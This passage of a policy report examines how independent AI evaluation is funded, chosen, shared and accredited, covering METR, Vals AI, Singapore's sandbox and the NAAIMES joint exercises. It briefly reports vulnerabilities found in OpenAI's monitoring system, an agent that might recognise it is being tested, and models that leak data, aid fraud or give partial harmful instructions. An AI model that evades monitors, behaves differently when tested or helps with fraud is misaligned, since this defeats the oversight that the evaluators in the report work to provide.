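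Such demands may matter more where lawmakers loosen requirements. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI Act with a law based on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Buyers there who want evidence of safety will more often have to request it themselves.

An insurer deciding what to charge the health company might ask how often the chatbot misses an emergency. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 would take the company's doctor the 250 hours of labelling described earlier. A hospital that wanted a different test would add to the work. Insurers and hospitals could therefore require stronger evidence in private contracts than the law does, without discounts for small firms.

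### Do testing duties protect large companies?

Fixed costs give large companies an advantage. Spending €400,000 on compliance would take 4% of annual turnover from a company with a turnover of €10 million, but 0.004% from one with €10 billion. The large company can also afford lawyers to interpret the rules and staff to help write them. California must consult outside groups, which may include start-ups, as it develops its criteria for auditors under SB 813, but a ten-person company will find it harder than a large one to send someone to the meetings.

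Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, argues that differences between state laws are especially expensive for smaller businesses, some of which might withdraw their services from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His examples, online age checks and conflicting definitions of AI products, do not show that audits of frontier developers hurt small firms. The thresholds in Illinois exempt small firms from such audits.

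Supporters of the FRONTIER Act present such thresholds as the solution. "Not every AI developer should be regulated the same way," said Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Exempting small developers protects them from fixed costs, but makes those costs begin abruptly at the threshold. A frontier developer in Illinois whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would have to start paying for a yearly audit, even if its model had not changed.

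In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Even an audit that makes no one safer can be a barrier to small firms, because they still have to pay for it.

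The case against exemptions is that a small company's product can harm people just as badly as a large company's. If the health company's chatbot had 50,000 conversations a month and gave harmful advice in 1% of them, 500 people a month would be at risk, however few staff the company had. A large company using the same model to suggest recipes might do far less damage.

This argument is persuasive for testing but much less so for paperwork. The health company should have to show that its chatbot recognises emergencies, and could probably do so with its doctor and some expert help. It could not easily spend €71,000 a year maintaining a quality system designed for a much larger manufacturer. Regulators could base the amount of testing on the harm a product might do, and the amount of documentation on what is needed to check those tests.

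## Who pays independent evaluators, and who chooses them?

When AI companies release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model and how they tested it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal to the developer. The other 166 or so average just over two per card.

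The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some had received money from developers they helped to evaluate. The evaluators' funding came mainly from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study found significantly more overlap than chance would explain, even in such a small field. These findings do not show that any funder changed a result, but they do mean that an evaluator who upset one funder might have few others to ask.

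The study could count only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. Counting citations also gives a test that took an afternoon the same weight as one that took a month, and it leaves out tests that the developer chose not to cite, of which there are probably many. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources on matters such as bias, privacy and labour. It found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial.

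### How evaluators raise money now

METR relies mainly on donations from foundations, pooled philanthropic funds and individuals. It also lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use a significant number of free tokens from the companies whose models it tests.

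In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to CNBC (2026). It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The figures are not strictly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. Even so, $71 million would pay METR's 25 technical staff for almost ten years at its lowest technical salary.

Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that tests how well models do professional work, raised $40 million the same month. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and that the company claims its revenue is eight times what it earned in all of 2025. Vals AI's staff has grown from eight to about 30 this year.

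*Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), written by the firm's partners, argues that a model can top a public benchmark and still struggle with the messy work a customer needs done. If customers will pay to find out whether a model can do that work, an evaluator can earn a living without charging developers. But Vals AI mainly measures how useful models are, so its success is weak evidence that anyone will pay for safety tests. Its independence also depends on who its customers are, because a hospital choosing a model wants an accurate score, whereas a developer wants a high one.

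Other evaluators mix sources of income. According to its *Support us* page, Epoch AI charges partners at least as much as industry consultants would, so that it does not subsidise their work. It spends any profit on its mission, mainly public research, and promises to disclose industry sponsorship. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, which gives it some financial interest in the industry it measures.

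Developers sometimes pay evaluators directly. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay for staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards. Anthropic justified paying directly by saying the work was urgent, and acknowledged that independent evaluation had no settled system of funding. CNBC reports that Anthropic wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

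### Does the new money reach smaller evaluators?

Announcements about METR and Vals AI show that money is entering the field, but not how widely it is distributed. If the agent-testing non-profit paid its four staff METR's lowest technical salary, $71 million would pay for 62 such organisations for a year. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who campaigns for outside verification, told CNBC that he expects an "influx of capital". The concentration found in the study of system cards suggests that much of the money may go to evaluators funders already know.

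Donors have understandable reasons to prefer established evaluators such as METR. They can check its past work, and assessing one large grant takes less time than assessing 62 small ones. Developers are also more likely to give METR access, without which a grant might achieve little. A new evaluator needs a record of good work to attract both money and access, but it needs both to build that record.

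The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls on developers to give outside evaluators free access to test models with systemic risk, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Free access could save the agent-testing non-profit most of its computing budget, but salaries would still be by far its largest cost.

### How payment can bias a result

An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to give the client the benefit of the doubt. Suppose an agent misuses a password in one of 800 attempts, and the developer argues that the instructions were ambiguous. The evaluator could reasonably count the attempt as a failure or discard it. An evaluator who decides many such cases in the client's favour can produce a misleading report without stating anything false.

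The company can also benefit from choosing among evaluators, even if they are all honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model. If the company can approach five in turn and publish only a favourable result, its chance of getting a pass rises to 67%, assuming their mistakes are independent. If it already knows which evaluator is the most lenient, it can hire and pay only that one.

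*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid credit rating agencies to judge the risk of the securities they were selling. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Some securities backed by risky mortgages therefore carried top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

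Refusing payment removes some of this pressure but does not give an evaluator independent access to the model. METR took no payment for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but it could not have done the work without OpenAI's records and free credits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators also have to worry about the consequences of an unfavourable report. A developer that disliked a report could choose a different evaluator for the next test.

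Individual staff may have conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many people with the right skills come from AI companies and may still hold shares they cannot yet sell. Others may hope to work for a company they are assessing. One safeguard is to remove anyone from an evaluation if they or a close relative own shares in the company. A four-person non-profit that had to do this might have nobody left who could run the test.

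### How far the lessons of financial auditing apply

A well-known warning from auditing is Arthur Andersen, which checked the accounts of the American energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie, the firm ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. Koivula and Tlaie add that research on financial auditing has found a systematic bias towards results that suit managers, but they do not say how large it is.

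The United States responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. It also set up a board, funded by compulsory fees on companies and brokers, to oversee auditors. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends a similar restriction for AI, so that an evaluator could not find a fault and then charge the developer for advice on fixing it.

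AI evaluators could face more pressure to be lenient than accountants do. An accountancy firm may have hundreds of clients, so it can survive losing one, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Accountants also follow detailed rules, while AI evaluators have far more freedom to choose a scaffold or decide how many attempts are enough, which makes leniency harder to prove.

On the other hand, Arthur Andersen was a business with large fees at stake, while METR is a non-profit that takes no money from the companies it tests. Large companies must also have financial audits, whereas most AI evaluation is still voluntary, so a developer could stop inviting evaluators if they all became stricter. Rules that work for compulsory audits might therefore reduce voluntary testing.

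Donors can also bias evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations* notes that evaluators and staff at frontier companies often share social networks and have similar ideas about which risks matter. An evaluator whose donors fear a catastrophe might pay too little attention to everyday harms, or find it easier to raise money after an alarming result. The history of auditing gives good reason to stop companies from choosing their own evaluators, but it cannot show how often AI evaluations have been biased in either direction.

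### Other ways to pay

The main options differ in who pays and how much control the payer keeps. Several proposals leave details open, so some entries below describe the likely outcome.

| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who may publish | Effect on a small developer | Effect on a new evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested company | The company | Depends on the contract | Pays the full price | Must win developers' trust |
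| Philanthropic donors | The donors | The evaluator, within any access agreement | Free, but donors may not be interested | Must persuade donors |
| Government, through grants | A public body | Depends on the grant and access terms | Free, if officials choose its kind of product | Can apply, if it has time |
| A pooled industry fund | The fund | Depends on the fund's rules | Fee can vary with size | May need a track record |
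| Companies that join a clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Depends on its rules | Can stay out | Gets assigned work once accredited |
| The company, using a licensed verifier | Probably the company, from an approved list | Depends on the law | Can stay out where the scheme is voluntary | Needs a licence |
| The company, for a cheaper insurance policy | The company or its insurer | Probably only the insurer sees the full report | Gains if the saving exceeds the cost | Needs the insurer's approval |

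**Philanthropy and government grants.** Donations let evaluators test models that no company has paid them to test, but Koivula and Tlaie call this funding unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donations are also unlikely to help the ten-person health-advice company, because a donor worried about AI-assisted weapons, for example, has little reason to pay for a test of one chatbot.

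*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund evaluation the way they fund national measurement laboratories. Its proposed public institutes would maintain tests, publish their methods and pay enough to recruit leading experts. The case for public money is that anyone can use a good test once it exists, even if they didn't help pay for it, so private organisations will tend to spend too little on developing one. The paper also argues that the law should protect these institutes from the companies they assess.

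Evaluators may need protection from politicians as well. According to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, November 2026), an Associated Press report based on unnamed sources, officials at the US government's AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. The report is not evidence that anyone altered a test, but an evaluator who expected the White House to read a draft might hesitate to criticise a company it favoured.

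Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. At the spending levels they considered, $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

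If five companies paid $30 million each, the fund would have $150 million, about twice what METR recently raised. But the scheme would be voluntary, so a company unhappy with its assessments could stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to have a record of red teaming and strong internal security. These requirements make sense for handling frontier models, but they would exclude many of the new groups that need the money most.

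Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, shows the limits of a voluntary fund. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years. The trust holds the contracts with the board's members, so Meta cannot simply dismiss a member who criticises it. But the board relies on Meta to add money when the trust runs low.

*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a fund that AI companies would be required to pay into. The arrangement would resemble the American system for reviewing medicines, in which drug companies pay fees that support the government's review but do not choose the reviewer. An administrator would collect fees on a sliding scale and assign evaluators, and neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the fund. Part of the money would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the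 original evaluators could veto, and another part would support training and newcomers.

To apply for an assignment, the agent-testing non-profit would submit a plan setting out its question, methods and price. A committee would first reject bidders without the necessary expertise or security, then compare the costs of the remaining bids and share work among qualified evaluators. The developer could object if it documented a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but not just because it preferred another evaluator. The non-profit would be paid as it completed agreed stages, regardless of what it found or how many failures it reported.

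The non-profit might have to give up some freedom to publish. Under this plan, the company and the oversight body would receive the full report, and the public would get a structured statement of what the test covered, the overall result and its limitations. That is better than a confidential report, but other researchers could not check the details. The plan also depends on several institutions that do not yet exist, and the people who wrote it work at evaluation organisations that could benefit from compulsory funding.

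A fund like this could help small developers only if larger ones subsidised them. If lawmakers extended Koivula and Tlaie's 0.05% rate to companies that use AI, and the health-advice company spent $200,000 a year on AI, it would pay $100. That would buy less than an hour of an expert red-teamer's time at the $139 hourly rate described earlier. The fund's administrator would have to decide whether testing one small medical chatbot was a good use of other companies' money.

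*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Companies that opted in would pay fees, some of which would help new auditors enter the market. It argues that private auditors should do the testing under government oversight, because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to rely on their own expertise.

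Neutral assignment would help the non-profit, which could get work without knowing anyone at a large developer. It would also prevent a company from hiring five evaluators and publishing only the best result. But a company that expected a bad report could avoid the scheme unless customers or lawmakers gave it a reason to join. Political pressure could remain a problem because the clearinghouse would be a federal body. Newcomers could also struggle to afford accreditation unless the fund paid for it.

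**Licensed private verifiers.** In the model promoted by Fathom, government sets the safety outcomes companies should achieve, and licensed organisations compete to check whether they do. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains that companies would opt in to gain a trusted signal and greater legal clarity. This resembles California's voluntary scheme. Connecticut has gone a little further with a pilot for up to five verifiers, in which companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

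Competition among verifiers could reward speed and skill, or it could reward leniency. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers that depended on AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence helps if the licensing body checks verifiers' work and removes those that are too lenient. A bill introduced in Ohio, for example, would let the state revoke a licence if the verifier lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Illinois will require auditors to be financially independent of large developers, though the developers will hire them.

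In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells accredited AI assurance describes a "giant loophole" in September's voluntary White House agreement and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm could gain from stricter accreditation, but the question still matters because an unlicensed evaluator can currently call itself independent without any outside body having checked its methods.

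Legal liability could discourage careless work, but it could also keep small evaluators out. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would have protected licensed verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That would let the non-profit accept an assignment without risking bankruptcy over an honest mistake. But a large verifier might then pay nothing to people harmed by a hasty test, so the licensing body would have to impose its own penalties.

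Insurers have a direct interest in accurate tests because they pay when a product they insure causes harm. After a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 German businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into TÜV, a group of organisations that now inspect products from cars to medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer large discounts to AI companies that pass credible independent assessments.

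An insurance discount saves a company money only if it is larger than the price of the evaluation. If the health-advice company paid $30,000 a year for insurance and got 20% off for passing a $20,000 evaluation, it would save $6,000 on the premium but be $14,000 worse off in the first year. The evaluation would pay for itself within a year only if the premium were at least $100,000. Evaluation could cost each company less if the insurer accepted one test for many companies with similar chatbots, but each company would still need to test its chatbot with its own instructions and users.

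Boiler failures were also frequent and local enough for inspectors and insurers to learn from them. Insurers have little comparable data on frontier-model catastrophes, which might harm people in many countries at once. Insurance also does not cover harms for which nobody can hold the company liable. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think stronger liability laws are necessary for insurance to reward careful testing.

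### Approval without control

Some critics think that evaluators should not work with developers on these terms. An evaluator who sees only what a company chooses to show may make an unsafe model look independently approved, and has no power to delay its release. NPR describes the relationship as "a lopsided power dynamic". OpenAI, for example, had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

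Even informal help from employees can depend on the company's goodwill. OpenAI recently fired three safety staff, two of whom believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI told CNBC that the three had broken rules on sensitive information, and disputed Balesni's account. Whichever account is right, employees who fear dismissal are less likely to tell an evaluator what it has missed.

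Evaluators have responded partly by setting conditions for their work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions cover access, pay that depends on results, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. METR publishes its conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any remaining conflicts in its reports on companies. OpenAI's embedded assessors also negotiated their own terms, including Apollo's right to explain the limits of its access.

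They can also point out that refusing to work with developers would leave the public with only the companies' own tests. METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system, although neither could make OpenAI fix them. Freedman thinks companies and evaluators will find it very difficult to settle these arrangements without government, but told CNBC that they should practise in the meantime.

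A forum post, *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, also defends limited roles. It argues that when the risks are greatest, companies will still have to supply most of the facts needed to assess them. Producing a fact, such as how often an agent misuses a password, takes different skills from judging all the evidence about a company's safety. The non-profit could run its password test well without claiming to have audited OpenAI, and another organisation could combine its result with other results.

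These replies are convincing when an evaluator can publish what it found and what it could not check. If the company can edit that account, the replies are much weaker, because readers may mistake a limited examination for a thorough one. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends accepting "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. If a developer allowed the non-profit only 100 attempts and hid the agent's raw reasoning, the non-profit could report that it found no misuse in those attempts but did not know whether the agent had recognised the test.

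## What can shared testing do for small organisations?

Suppose twenty small companies sell health-advice chatbots, and each wants a thorough test of whether its chatbot recognises emergencies. The test costs $200,000 to build and $5,000 to run on one product. If each company builds and runs its own, they spend $4.1 million in total. If they build one together and each run it once, they spend $300,000, or $15,000 each.

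Each company pays $25,000 for a shared test if ten join, but $105,000 if only two do. Every company also has a reason to let the others build the test and ask to use it later. Someone therefore has to get firm commitments before the work starts, or find a government or donor to pay for it.

### How adaptation reduces the saving

The twenty chatbots will differ. One may serve parents of young children, another may answer in Urdu, and a third may book appointments, so it can do harm through its actions as well as its advice. Each company has to adapt the shared test to its own product:

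> cost per company = building cost / number of companies + adaptation + running cost

| Adaptation per product | Cost per company | Total for twenty | Saving on $4.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $300,000 | 93% |
| $20,000 | $35,000 | $700,000 | 83% |
| $100,000 | $115,000 | $2.3 million | 44% |
| $180,000 | $195,000 | $3.9 million | 5% |

Professional testers expect to adapt tests heavily to each product. In The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, criticises testers who only run public datasets and generic attack prompts against a client's system. He says a proper test has to fit the product's uses, connected tools and data. Leung has a commercial interest in this view because Vulcan sells testing, but findings from a government-backed pilot in Singapore support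 it. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, clinical applications have to meet a stricter standard than customer-service chatbots, and connecting a model to existing data and systems creates more places where it can fail.

Companies save most by sharing the parts of a test that do not depend on the product. They can already share software such as Inspect and publish their results in a common format. The twenty health companies could also share a human baseline. If ten nurses each answered 200 messages at five minutes a message, the work would take about 167 hours, or just over eight hours per company.

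Sharing is less attractive when an organisation's own test is cheap. The ten-person company's own test would take its doctor about 71 hours, or roughly $9,900 at the red-teamers' rate of $139 an hour. That is less than its $15,000 share of the joint test, so it should join only if the joint test gives better evidence.

A shared test can also spread a mistake. Suppose any test has a 10% chance of missing the danger of a particular symptom. If the twenty companies test separately and their mistakes are independent, about two will miss it, and the other eighteen could warn them. With one shared test, there is a 10% chance that all twenty will miss it. Each company could reduce this risk by adding some of its own cases and telling the others about any failures it finds.

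### Schemes open to small developers

In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on its behalf. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, the institute's voluntary testing had until then involved large companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Scale AI announced that, under the agreement, model builders "of all sizes" could test a model once and, if they wished, share the results with safety institutes in several countries.

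The partners gave no prices in the announcement and promised more details within weeks, so it is evidence of what they intended, not of what small builders received. The planned tests covered subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, so they would have been little use to the health-advice company, which rents its model and worries about medical advice.

The plan also had weaknesses as a source of independent evidence. Builders could withhold poor results, so the shared results might make the models look better than they were. Scale AI mainly supplies training data for AI, as FedScoop notes, so it would have a conflict of interest if it tested a customer's model.

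Singapore has published more about what its pilot and sandbox delivered. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), ran a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places. The foundation required each application to be in use or heading for release, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it.

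The testing ran from March to May 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* puts the effort at "hundreds of hours". If that is the total for all 17 applications, the average was at most about 60 hours each, less than the 71 hours the health company's doctor would need. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

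In July 2025 the foundation followed the pilot with the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which still matches companies with testers. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) lists a total of 30 tested applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. This appears to include the pilot's 17, so the sandbox would have added 13 in about ten months. The additions include a chatbot that helps junior doctors at Changi General Hospital look up guidance on diagnosis and doses, as well as products from a university medical school and from ST Engineering, a large defence and engineering group. The foundation does not report how many participants were small.

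AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) says that guidance and introductions are free, but the testing firm may charge for its work. In 2025 the foundation was working towards paying part of these fees, on conditions that included testing in Singapore, but it had not announced any amounts.

The health-advice company would get help choosing its tests and finding a tester, but not a certificate to show a hospital or insurer. Its results would stay confidential, although it would have to publish some details of how the test worked, including the effort involved.

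A small organisation might not get into the sandbox, because each application has to add something new to the foundation's knowledge, such as an industry or type of risk that earlier tests did not cover. The sandbox has already tested a hospital chatbot, so an ordinary health chatbot in English might not qualify, though one that answers in Urdu might. The rule makes sense for a scheme for learning how testing works, but it means that hundreds of companies with similar chatbots cannot all expect a place.

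Those companies can still use the guidance that came out of the scheme. In January 2026, IMDA published a starter kit that covers five main risks of language-model applications, how to test for each and how to interpret the results. In October, it released another for agents, which Chee (2026) describes in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*. The new kit checks which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and what decisions it made, so it could help the four-person non-profit design its password test.

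**Britain and the European Union.** The British government has an £11 million fund for developing methods and tools, according to *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in an OECD policy database. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, reports that in January 2026 the government announced £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. She calls the centre a "central pillar" of the fund, but does not say whether its £10.5 million comes out of the £11 million. If it does, £0.5 million is left for other projects.

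The centre will support businesses, start-ups and researchers that develop assurance tools. The health-advice company would benefit only after one of them had built a tool that suited it. The non-profit might gain more from another part of the government's plan, which is to work with industry to establish what information developers should give evaluators (techUK, *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation launches Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*).

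The European Union helps fund testing facilities for AI in health care, manufacturing, farming and cities. Their main attraction is a realistic setting, such as a hospital, which a ten-person company would find hard to arrange. The setting matters more for a surgical robot than for a chatbot, which the company can test from its own office.

### Does sharing make small evaluators independent?

A small evaluator that joins a shared test may do much of the work without deciding what the test measures or being able to repeat it. Adan and colleagues developed the PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence) framework to study this problem.

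They divide power into design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computing, data, money and model access that the test depends on. Access covers the terms on which an evaluator gets these resources, such as how long the evaluator can use them and whether the provider can withdraw them. Adequacy concerns whether the test is rigorous enough for its purpose and suits local conditions. Independence combines the freedom, practical ability and continuity described earlier.

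Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They started with more than 200 sources, and three researchers coded every project. In four projects, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design. In another five, African teams led the design without controlling any infrastructure, and two of those teams ran no models. In the remaining three, African teams led the design and had at least some control of the infrastructure.

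Only two projects reached a high level of independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a grant to pay for about 20 hours of processor time to train and test speech-recognition models. SAfriSenti, a South African university project on detecting sentiment in tweets, had no specific funding and used the universities' own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Independent testing therefore does not always need much money, but both teams worked with models they could run themselves, which the non-profit cannot do with a closed frontier agent.

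Uhura, a benchmark for science questions and truthfulness in six African languages, is closer to the non-profit's situation. An African research community designed it and used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with free credits from OpenAI. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team published its own findings, but it could see only the models' inputs and outputs, and the providers could have ended its access. The commercial programmes that gave these projects credits or computing do not publish their rules on what researchers may publish.

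No project that had only design authority achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat tests. The result also depends on how they classified funding. They treated a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control and a company's credits as only partly so, because the company could withdraw them. The distinction is reasonable, but a foundation can also decline to renew a grant. A stricter rule would have left SAfriSenti as the only clear case of high independence.

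### Who did what in the joint exercises

The African results might simply reflect a lack of money. To check this, Adan and colleagues recorded what ten institutes did in three joint exercises run by NAAIMES, the international testing network, whose members are mostly from high-income countries.

In the first exercise, in November 2024, the United States, Britain and Singapore tested one open-weight model on three benchmarks. The second, in February 2025, tested two open-weight models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts, and included separate cybersecurity tests. The third, in July 2025, tested whether agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

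| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

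The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the second exercise, for example, Singapore ran the main tests in all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for the people who checked the answers.

Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its staff marked answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language, noting that models sometimes gave part of a set of harmful instructions despite adding a disclaimer. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which Singapore ran on its own platform with a scoring guide it supplied. Of the four institutes that helped design the third exercise without leading it, only Kenya had no recorded model runs.

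Canada had no recorded runs either, although it is a high-income country. Its staff translated and checked material in Cantonese and Farsi, and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results. National income alone therefore does not explain who ran the models. A developer's refusal to give access does not explain who ran them in the second exercise either, because anyone could download the two main models it tested. The division of work may have come from a lack of computing power or staff, the way the leads organised the exercise, or an agreement that suited everyone.

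### Scoring in less widely used languages

In most of the third exercise's risk categories, automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of results, depending on which model did the scoring. Kenya could check the Kiswahili scores, but it had not chosen the judges or written their instructions. India has no institute in the network, so nobody represented it in the tests of Telugu and Hindi.

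Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice these errors had the least control over the scoring. They do not claim that the lack of control caused the errors. In the second exercise, the judge disagreed with human reviewers most often in Japanese (18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0%), even though Japan helped to lead the exercise and ran its own tests. Giving local institutes more control may help them find and fix a bad judge, but it does not make the judge accurate.

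The study has other limits. It relies on published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members', so an institute with no recorded runs may still have done some. The report on the first exercise, for example, names only its three leaders. Two of the three exercises are also among the twelve African projects, because Kenya took part, so the two sets of findings overlap. With so few cases, the pattern might have been different if one or two institutes had taken different roles.

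The four-person non-profit should settle its role before joining a shared test. It might agree to write ten agent tasks in return for a place in the project. If only the lead organisation ran the tasks, the non-profit could not repeat them when the next model came out or check a result it doubted. It should ask for direct access to the model and the right to keep using its tasks and publish its own analysis.

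### How accreditation could help a buyer

A company that wants outside testing may not know which testers are good. When Singapore announced an accreditation scheme for testers in May 2026, the minister responsible, Josephine Teo, said that companies naturally ask "who can I trust as a tester?", according to Md Nur in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*. Accreditation means that an outside body has checked a tester's competence and, in some schemes, its independence.

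The value of accreditation depends on how well the checks separate competent evaluators from incompetent ones. Suppose 60 out of 100 testing firms are competent. A careful check accredits 90% of competent applicants and 20% of incompetent ones.

| Scheme | Accredited firms | Share of them that are competent | Competent firms without accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful check, and everyone applies | 62 | 87% | 6 |
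| Careful check, but 20 competent small firms do not apply | 44 | 82% | 24 |
| A formality that 95% of all firms pass | 95 | 60% | 3 |

Without an accreditation scheme, a buyer who picks a firm at random has a 60% chance of getting a competent one. Careful checks by the scheme raise this to 87%. If 20 competent small firms stay out because applying is too much work, the buyer still does well, but can't tell those firms from the incompetent ones that failed. If accreditation becomes a formality, the buyer's chance stays at 60% and testers have the extra work of applying.

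Singapore's scheme, the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, is now running. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists it among three initiatives that IMDA announced on 14 October, and AI Verify Foundation has accredited a first batch of firms. Firms that expressed early interest included specialists such as Vulcan and Resaro, as well as the large accounting firms PwC and Ernst & Young.

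AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* requires applicants to prove their technical skill in the specific kinds of test they sell. They must also have a relevant track record, sound finances, enough capacity and a commitment to doing business in Singapore. There are no fees, and accreditation lasts 12 months. The foundation warns buyers that accreditation covers a defined set of risks, does not guarantee that a tested product is safe and does not cover later changes to it.

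The non-profit might not qualify, even though its engineers could do the tests. The scheme is for companies that sell testing as a service, while the non-profit has no customers, no long record and no connection to Singapore. If one employee also spent three weeks a year on the application paperwork, that would cost about $16,000 at METR's lowest technical salary. This would be negligible for PwC, but spread over the non-profit's four evaluations a year, it would add about $4,100 to each, nearly as much as the $4,800 computing bill.

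Buyers can also mistake one kind of accreditation for another. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, has accredited the standards organisation BSI to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. BSI checks whether a company has suitable procedures for controlling its AI. A company could pass that check even if its chatbot misses heart attacks, because the check doesn't require anyone to test what the chatbot tells customers.

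### Grades for testers and for tests

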